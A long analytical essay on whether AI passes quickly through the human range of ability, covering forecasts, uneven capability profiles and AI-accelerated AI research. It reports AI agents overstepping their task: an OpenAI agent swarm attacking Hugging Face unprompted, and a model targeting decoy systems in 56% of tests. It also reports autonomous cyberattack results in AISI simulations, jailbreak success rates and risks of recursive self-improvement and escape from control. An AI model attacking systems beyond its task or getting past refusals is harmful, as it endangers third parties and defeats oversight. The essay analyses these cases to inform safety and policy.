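Some of the revisions reported in 2026 concern when powerful AI will arrive, and are easily confused with changes of view about the human range. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attracted wide attention in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The following January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported that he was rethinking his timeline. In April, Kokotajlo wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that his group was adjusting its expectations about timelines and takeoff speeds as evidence came in, and tentatively planned to publish quarterly updates.

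If models had already entered the human range by 2024, as Yudkowsky suggested, each year of delay in matching the best humans adds a year to the time AI takes to cross that range. Someone who moves their forecast for that milestone from 2027 to 2030 has doubled the crossing time, counted from 2024, from three years to six, even if they never mention it. If models had not yet entered the range, the extra years could come before they do, so a later date doesn't by itself imply a wider range.

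Scott Alexander changed his account of what AI was missing. In 2017 he had put everything from mice to Einstein on a single imaginary scale. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he writes that AI is in a certain sense already "smart" enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It can answer quantum physics problems, which he says take a higher IQ than most of those jobs. He says it falls short because it is confused, hallucinates, doesn't act well on its own initiative and has little awareness of its situation.

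His forecasts allow plenty of time for these faults to last. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. By his median date, AI would have been smart enough in one sense but not good enough in others for at least eight years. That would be odd on his old single scale, but a capability profile can describe it easily. The quantum physics example assumes a little too much, though. Solving such problems is good evidence that a person has the intelligence most office jobs need, because the two usually go together in people, but whether they go together in AI is the question in dispute.

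The sharpest argument in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* was also about the generality claim. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that the methods AI finds for problems we want it to solve would readily carry over to problems we don't want it to solve. He said you can't build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The review's pseudonymous writer, lc, thought this had proved wrong in the way that mattered. AI companies were spending billions of dollars on training environments for particular skills, and a model improved much faster at the skill it trained on than at anything else. If practice carried over so well, lc asked, why didn't the companies just train on mathematics, which is cheap, and wait for their models to get better at law and software engineering?

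Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended Yudkowsky. He said the claim was about AI that could do work as demanding as AI safety research, and that nobody had ever denied that developers could build a narrow chess program. He argued that special training could push a model only a little ahead of the frontier in one field, and that each new generation improved across many fields at once. He guessed that if a company trained a model only on mathematics, it would soon stop improving even at mathematics, because without variety it would learn tricks that work only on its practice problems.

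Another commenter mostly agreed with lc. This person had thought there was some chance that gains from reinforcement learning would spread to other skills as easily as the early gains in following instructions had. When OpenAI's o1 and o3 came out, the gains seemed to spread very little, so the commenter began to expect slightly longer timelines. The small-model experiments partly support both sides, since training on mathematics helped with some other subjects but not all. To settle the question for leading models, lc suggested asking AI companies what share of the gains from training in software engineering shows up in other tasks. In lc's view, the companies have surely measured this, but Habryka noted that people who work there rarely talk about such things.

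## Could a fast passage still come when the remaining gaps close?

Yudkowsky has conceded that AI is taking longer than he expected to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. Some people who defend his drawing accept this and still expect a fast passage. They think today's models are crossing the range slowly for reasons specific to those models, and that a different kind of AI, or the same kind without its remaining weaknesses, would cross it quickly.

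### Did copying people slow AI down?

One explanation for the delay is that language models learn by imitation. Pretraining takes a network from random numbers to something like human ability within months, because text by ordinary people is easy to collect. Text that could teach a model to think like Einstein is much harder to find. On this account, models quickly reached the level of the people they imitated and have improved slowly since, with each step needing new research. The delay would then reflect the training method rather than the distance between a dull person and a genius. AlphaZero, which did not learn from human games, went from random moves to superhuman chess in a single training run.

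The best reply is that measured progress shows no such slowdown. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since reasoning models came out, and METR's time horizon has been doubling faster since 2024.

A defender of the imitation story could answer that each step now takes far more effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model gains about 6.5 index points each time its training computation grows by a factor of 2.7. The top score rises by about 14 points a year, so a year's progress takes roughly a ninefold increase in computing power, whether from more chips or better algorithms. But the increase needed for each gain doesn't seem to have grown near the human level. The relationship has stayed close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude, whereas the imitation story predicts a bend.

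However, the index relies heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning lets models go beyond what they copied. The imitation explanation could still be right for skills that no program can score.

### Is something essential missing?

Another defence is that today's models aren't the kind of mind the drawing was about. On this view, they can write what a dull or clever person would, but they lack whatever makes people generally capable. If so, they have never been at the village idiot's level, and the speed claim is untested.

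AI might still pass quickly through the human range once the remaining gaps close, but it is hard to say what would count against this claim. If an AI counts as having closed the gaps only once it leaps ahead, no observation could prove the claim wrong. Defenders would have to name the missing ability in advance, without mentioning speed. For example, they could say that an AI qualifies once it can learn an unfamiliar job over several months and keep the skill without notes. If AI was still between the worst and best professionals five years after that, the claim would be wrong. If it went from the level of the worst to that of the best in weeks, that would strongly support the claim.

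Many people used to think reasoning might be the missing part. Models then learned to reason at length, and progress sped up, but they didn't go from dull to genius overall in a month. Someone who now names a different missing part may be right, but should probably be less confident than before.

A better argument for a sudden change doesn't rely on an unexplained factor. *On Jaggedness* (2026) treats a job as a series of tasks that all have to go well. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and an AI succeeds at each of the first nine 95% of the time but at the tenth only 10% of the time. It completes the whole job in about 6% of attempts. If its success rate on the tenth task rises to 95%, it completes the job in about 60% of attempts, so fixing one weakness has taken it from nearly useless to fairly good at the job.

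The jump is smaller if a person can do the tenth task. If the person succeeds at it 95% of the time, the two together already complete 60% of jobs, so the AI's improvement changes who does the work more than how much gets done. *On Jaggedness* points out that some jobs are too messy to divide this way, and the jump would still happen in those. But jobs have different weak points, so the jumps needn't all come at once. A fast jump also requires the weak skill to improve quickly, which the arithmetic assumes.

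### Knowledge in place of intelligence

Models might also be using knowledge to make up for lower intelligence. Suppose a test score is intelligence plus one point for every tenfold increase in the number of books the test-taker has read. A person with an intelligence of 6 who has read 1,000 books scores 9. A model with an intelligence of 2 has to read 10 million books to match that, and 100 million to gain one more point.

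If the village idiot and Einstein are two points apart, the model has to read a hundred times as much to get from one to the other. That could take years even though the distance is short. But if a new method raised the model's intelligence from 2 to 6, its score would jump from 9 to 13, far above the person's.

The profiles that Prunty and colleagues measured fit this account, since factual knowledge was the systems' strongest ability. The ARC-AGI-3 games fit it less well, because GPT-6 Astra learned them in few moves even though they require almost no facts. A defender can answer that models also know a lot about how to solve puzzles. But if knowledge includes all know-how, it isn't clear what "intelligence" would still mean. The account needs a separate measure of intelligence, perhaps how little experience a model needs to gain a lasting skill. It also needs evidence that raising intelligence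 would improve everything else.

### Three fast crossings that take twelve years

Suppose AI takes two years to cross the human range in each of three skills, but enters the range in 2018 for the first, 2023 for the second and 2028 for the third. Each crossing is fast, but the whole passage lasts from 2018 to 2030. When AI reaches the bottom of the range in the third skill, it has been superhuman at the first for eight years.

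We can compare ways of judging this AI by scoring each skill from 0 for a beginner to 100 for the best human, and assuming that each score rises by 50 points a year once it starts to rise.

| How we judge the AI | Enters the human range | Passes the best human | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best skill | 2018 | 2020 | 2 years |
| Average skill, counting anything above 100 as 100 | 2018 | 2030 | 12 years |
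| Average skill, counting superhuman scores in full | 2018 | Mid-2023 | 5.5 years |
| Worst skill | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |

Someone judging by the best skill would call the speed claim confirmed in 2020, but would call it refuted if they used the capped average, which shows a twelve-year passage with two three-year stretches of no progress. The uncapped average is a worse guide than either to what the AI can do, because it passes 100 in the middle of 2023, when the scores are 275, 25 and 0.

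Measured by its worst skill, AI stays below the human range until 2028 and then moves beyond it within two years, which looks just like the classical picture. A fast passage could still come in this sense, but it would be the last stage of a long one.

We also have to use the same measure for the start and end of the crossing. If we measure from when the worst skill enters the human range to when the best skill leaves it, the crossing time is minus eight years, because the best skill left first. Yudkowsky's remark that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024 has a milder form of this problem, because by then AI had been beating the best humans at chess and Go for years.

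*On Jaggedness* describes a similar split among people who assess real systems. Those who look at the worst performance see slow progress, because every model so far makes basic mistakes on some tasks, while those who look at the best see fast progress. The essay calls the worst skill a lagging indicator, because by the time it reaches the human level, the average skill will be far above that level. The essay's example is a hypothetical AI that could reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers from the physics of 1904 but still lost to the best human at selling business software. Judged by its worst skill, that AI would still be within the human range.

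The example assumes that models cross the human range as quickly on the last skills as on the others, which favors the claim that the passage will be fast. The last skills may well take longer, because developers have had the most time to work on them and haven't succeeded.

### Is there a ladder at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a single ladder of intelligence is misleading. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that comparisons of intelligence between species are poorly defined, and that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as people had before modern technology, but far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. Yudkowsky used skyscrapers as evidence of what a small change in the brain can do. Narayanan and Kapoor would give more of the credit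 to tools, and they count AI as a tool.

They also expect few real-world tasks on which AI will leave people as far behind as it has in chess. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting results fit this so far, since the best system has only matched superforecasters. AI has beaten expert debaters at persuasion, but getting someone to give away part of a £1 bonus is a very mild case of acting against their interests.

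Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the ladder seems right. In the three-skill example, the AI had no single level in 2026. But this doesn't show that progress will be slow, because AI can quickly cross the human range in one skill after another even if there is no ladder. Their case for slow change rests more on how long organisations take to adopt new technology.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

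Yudkowsky expected the leap to come around the time AI could do AI research. Evidence on this has changed quickly during 2026, and most of it comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that to cross it, AI's overall capabilities must be improving, or be expected to improve, twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross the threshold and wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post from November, reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in September. That estimate still didn't show a clear, sustained doubling.

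METR then published an 11-week investigation on 5 November, using interviews, confidential research and results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain. By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

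Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic's filing for a share sale said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The interval includes 2, so the data fit either view. The result depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. According to the November blog post, the previous estimate was about 1.7, and someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate had barely changed.

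People remain heavily involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No area Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Research could go twice as fast without an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. By their rough estimate, continued acceleration requires each extra index point to make research at least 15% more productive.

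Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point a model scores has recently corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that a model from this spring made them four times as productive. Sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was very likely too high, so the true gain per point may be below 9%, but they also expect it to be rising.

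Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. Since 9% is about 0.6 of what is needed, this is like Yudkowsky's reactor with a k of 0.6, where each improvement eventually leads to a total of 2.5 improvements, counting itself. Progress could settle at about two and a half times its old pace without running away, so we can't tell from METR's 1.9 which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and similarly concludes that progress can be rapid without being self-sustaining, and that it can become self-sustaining before anyone sees it accelerate.

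Newer self-reports are also inconclusive. The Indian Express reports that employees with Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If four months passed and Anthropic's index normally rises about as fast as Epoch's, the models gained about nine points in that time. Reported productivity then rose by 8% per point, no more than before. But if the newest model is fewer than five points ahead of Mythos 5, the increase was above 15% per point.

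The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which efficiency grows tenfold each year. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, which AI would already have passed. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

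Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In a simple version, AI progresses at twice the old pace, so a year's worth of progress takes six months. If that doubles the pace again, the next year's worth takes three months, then six weeks, and the whole series adds up to twelve months. This total depends on every round doubling the pace. If the gains from each round shrink fast enough, AI still improves quickly, but without this runaway acceleration.

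### Would faster research close the remaining gaps?

AI could speed up AI research without becoming good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to start in the narrow abilities, because software, mathematics and similar work are easy to check. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from benchmark scores, so it may mostly reflect the narrow abilities. It isn't evidence that models are learning other skills, such as judging parking spaces, twice as fast.

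Even narrow progress may come in spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold cut in the computing that process uses reduces the total from 100 units to 55. A second tenfold cut saves only another 4.5, because the other process still uses 50.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers have said that agents working alone find only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. METR's test on a small language model fits this. The best agents sped up its training by only about 1.5%, while the 82 improvements made by people, as reported by The Decoder, averaged about 4% each. But the agents started after most of those improvements had been made, and people found the late ones hard too, so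 this isn't good evidence that the agents have reached a fixed limit.

Some evidence also suggests that models are improving at the less mechanical parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared people's and Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time in April, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. But these were separate decisions, and agents that had to carry out a whole project still got stuck on open questions in the summer.

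Other limits are physical or political. New algorithms may work well only in larger training runs, and testing them at that scale takes chips, which adding AI researchers doesn't provide. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. METR found no convincing evidence that Anthropic would face a major bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis from the public report, so outsiders can't check it.

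Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very little experience and updates its weights while people are using it. Models would then have the lasting learning they lack today, and this is probably the most plausible way they could still pass quickly through the remaining skills at a late stage. But feedback on some of those skills is slow. A salesperson may wait six months to find out whether a deal will close, and a faster algorithm doesn't make the customer decide sooner. However, thousands of copies could learn from different customers at the same time, so AI might need only months to gain experience that takes a person many years.

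## What does uneven progress change in the argument for AI risk?

Much of the early worry about AI was based on the assumption that it would pass through the human range too quickly for anyone to react. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) shows how much depended on that assumption. He wrote it just after OpenAI's founders announced that they would share their AI with everyone. He thought sharing made sense if AI "saunters lazily from infrahuman to human to superhuman", because there would then be many AIs at about the same level, people could adjust them until they cooperated, and the main question would be who controlled them. But he thought sharing would be dangerous if AI leapt from a cow's level to a superhuman one within a month.

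The fast version supports three conclusions:

- There would be little warning. Alexander expected the US government to act against anyone who became even a quarter as powerful as it was. An AI user could therefore overpower it only if the AI improved too quickly for officials to notice or respond.
- Nobody could learn much from weaker systems. An AI that behaved well at a cow's level might not do so at a superhuman level, where it would have many more ways to cause trouble.
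- One project could pull far ahead, because its rivals would have no time to catch up.

AI has spent years in the human range instead, so we can compare each conclusion with what happened.

### Did the warnings lead to action?

Language models have been within the human range at some skills since about 2020, and the people who build them now warn about them openly. In September, Amodei (2026), now Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow how quickly they make models more capable. He did so because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test that summer without being asked to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

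An Anthropic co-founder proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The companies slowed down a little. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks after the incident and restarted one large run only on 28 August. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the companies haven't given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

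Governments have been slower. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Trump and six technology executives signed an accord later that month, but it is voluntary.

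By December, there were further efforts to regulate AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills that would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. They also report that a White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes lawmakers as still struggling to keep up with the technology.

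Voters may speed this up. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Because the poll combined AI with data centres, some of these voters may care more about electricity bills than about losing control of AI.

Years of warning have produced some voluntary restraint and very little law. Alexander was probably too confident that governments would act once they noticed a danger. His exact claim is still untested, though, because no AI company is close to a quarter as powerful as the US government.

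AI's slow passage through the human range also allowed a relatively harmless incident to serve as a warning. Amodei and OpenAI both cite the Hugging Face incident, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as a reason for slowing down. If AI had become superhuman within a month, the first serious accident might have involved a system that could do catastrophic damage.

### What weaker systems can teach

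Amodei doubts that the early years in the human range helped safety research much. He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying the alignment of those models (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls current models a "gold mine" of insight and thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

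If he is right, the useful period is much shorter than the time AI spends in the human range. It starts when models are capable enough to misbehave in revealing ways and ends when they can do enormous damage. By his own estimate of 6 to 12 months, it could be nearly over. But he may be too dismissive of the earlier years. The UK's AI Security Institute has been building increasingly hard tests of cyber ability since 2023, and it could measure the models of 2026 because it had started early.

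OpenAI gives an example of learning from a weaker model. After the Hugging Face incident, it added decoys to the hardest tasks from the same evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests when OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, while GPT-6 Astra never targeted them.

Alexander thought a fast takeoff would rule out this kind of correction. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence about the failures Alexander was worried about, which only a more capable model could produce.

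### No runaway leader so far

No single project is far ahead of all the others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But AI companies are less evenly matched than Alexander's slow scenario suggested. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate and that other companies will find it hard to catch up.

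Close competition also makes it harder to use the time that a slow passage provides. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who skips testing. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because testing takes time. Amodei wants companies to slow down together for the same reason, but he says some of the necessary agreements are legally difficult without government support. He also rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

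### A dangerous skill can arrive early

When a model's abilities are uneven, it can gain a dangerous skill, such as breaking into well-protected computers, while still failing at things most adults find easy. If all abilities rose together, a model with that skill would also be good at nearly everything else, and people would get some warning from its general competence.

Cyber ability is the clearest case. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level exercises before April 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

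These exercises test separate skills, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

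Mythos Preview's main advantage over Opus 4.6 was that it sometimes completed every step, which raised its average. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across ten attempts. The other seven attempts averaged only about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6.

The simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-run company because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute had also directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

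Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower. About a month later, in May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. Chance could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but completing Cooling Tower was new.

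OpenAI went further in September, when it judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the first time it had given any model that rating. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

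This is OpenAI's own assessment, based on benchmarks and expert-led tests. The same model does far worse than people on the visual questions that people can answer at a glance.

The public had some warning, but not much. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level, which it confirmed 25 days later. OpenAI had released the first model it treated as "High", the level below, only in February.

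Forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened this to 4.7 months in February. At the first rate, capabilities would grow about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second, about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though this may have been a one-time jump.

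Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5's release didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe. That is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't show that the model's cyber skills are harmless, because safeguards and defenders may have prevented attacks.

### Does unevenness make AI safer?

Unevenness can reduce some dangers. Morris and colleagues argue that a very jagged system may depend on people to make up for its weaknesses, so it is arguably less likely to escape human control than a system that is good at everything. They add that complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill.

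Gaps in a model's abilities are some reassurance about an AI acting alone, but less about misuse. A criminal who already has a target, a plan and common sense may need only the technical skill that the model supplies. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse requests for such help, and it refused 91.5% of them in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried eight times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses other safeguards and limits who can use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

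Accidents are another concern. Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman technical ability but lacks the common sense to use it safely. The Hugging Face incident fits this description fairly well, because the agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task.

### Why one threshold isn't enough

An average score can't distinguish a mediocre system from one with a dangerous peak. Suppose that 50 is the human average on each of five skills:

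| | Cyber ability | Persuasion | Planning | Memory | Everyday vision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System B | 95 | 65 | 45 | 25 | 20 | 50 |

A law that applied to systems with an average score of at least 50 would treat System A and System B the same. If it applied only to systems that scored at least 50 on every skill, it would cover System A but not System B, even though System B is far better at breaking into computers. A separate threshold of 90 for cyber ability would cover System B.

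OpenAI's cyber threshold works like the separate limit. Some proposed laws use broader definitions. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a House bill that would ban AI that surpasses people's cognitive abilities "across most fields" or that can destroy or disempower humanity. A model with only one dangerous ability wouldn't meet the first condition, and might not meet the second even if it could do great damage.

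The bill would also pause development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about 33 times as many as GPT-3 needed. This rule would probably cover the leading models, but it is based on the amount of computation used in training, and two models trained with the same amount can have very different peak abilities.

Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both the peaks in a model's abilities and the "floor", its general level of ability. Anyone who watches only the floor could miss a sudden peak. In January, less than three months before Mythos Preview came out, Morris and colleagues gave the example of an unexpected jump in finding software flaws, which could endanger banks and power grids before defenders were ready. The floor matters too, because a strong skill may have little effect if the model can't plan or remember anything, and because a higher floor makes new peaks more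 likely.

The order in which abilities arrive also affects how people should prepare. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the habit of extending a trend to its end point and ignoring what happens on the way. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at nearly everything, but expects a turbulent transition in which some skills are easy to use on a huge scale while others barely work. She would rather ask how soon things will get "crazy" than when AGI will arrive, because people define AGI so differently.

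Her most practical advice is that she thinks people should work now on the AI skills needed for defence, such as doing safety research and protecting computer networks. If all abilities rose together, it might make sense to wait until AI was good enough at these tasks, but if progress is uneven, they might be among the last it learns to do. The evidence so far supports her. Models have become very good at finding security flaws, a skill that defenders can use as well as attackers, but they still lack the judgment that open-ended research, presumably including safety research, requires.

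### The range above the best humans

AI may improve quickly beyond the human range even after spending years within it. *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, accepts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. But it argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best scientists, because connecting ten times as many chips is easier than enlarging the human birth canal to allow for bigger brains. Alexander made a similar point in 2015, when he wrote that it took all of history up to the 19th century to build a vehicle as fast as a person, and only four more years to build one twice as fast.

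These are good reasons to think that AI won't stop at the human level, but they don't show that progress will speed up there. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training computation yields only about a year of progress at the recent rate, so AI trained on more chips could surpass the best humans without a sudden jump. Self-improvement could cause such a jump, and METR found that Anthropic's models are already improving nearly twice as fast as before, so it is risky to plan on several more years of slow progress.

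Amodei's November essay proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people. Such limits would require a way to measure how fast AI is improving. An index that mostly tests mathematics and programming might detect an acceleration in AI research but could easily miss a sudden gain in some other dangerous skill.
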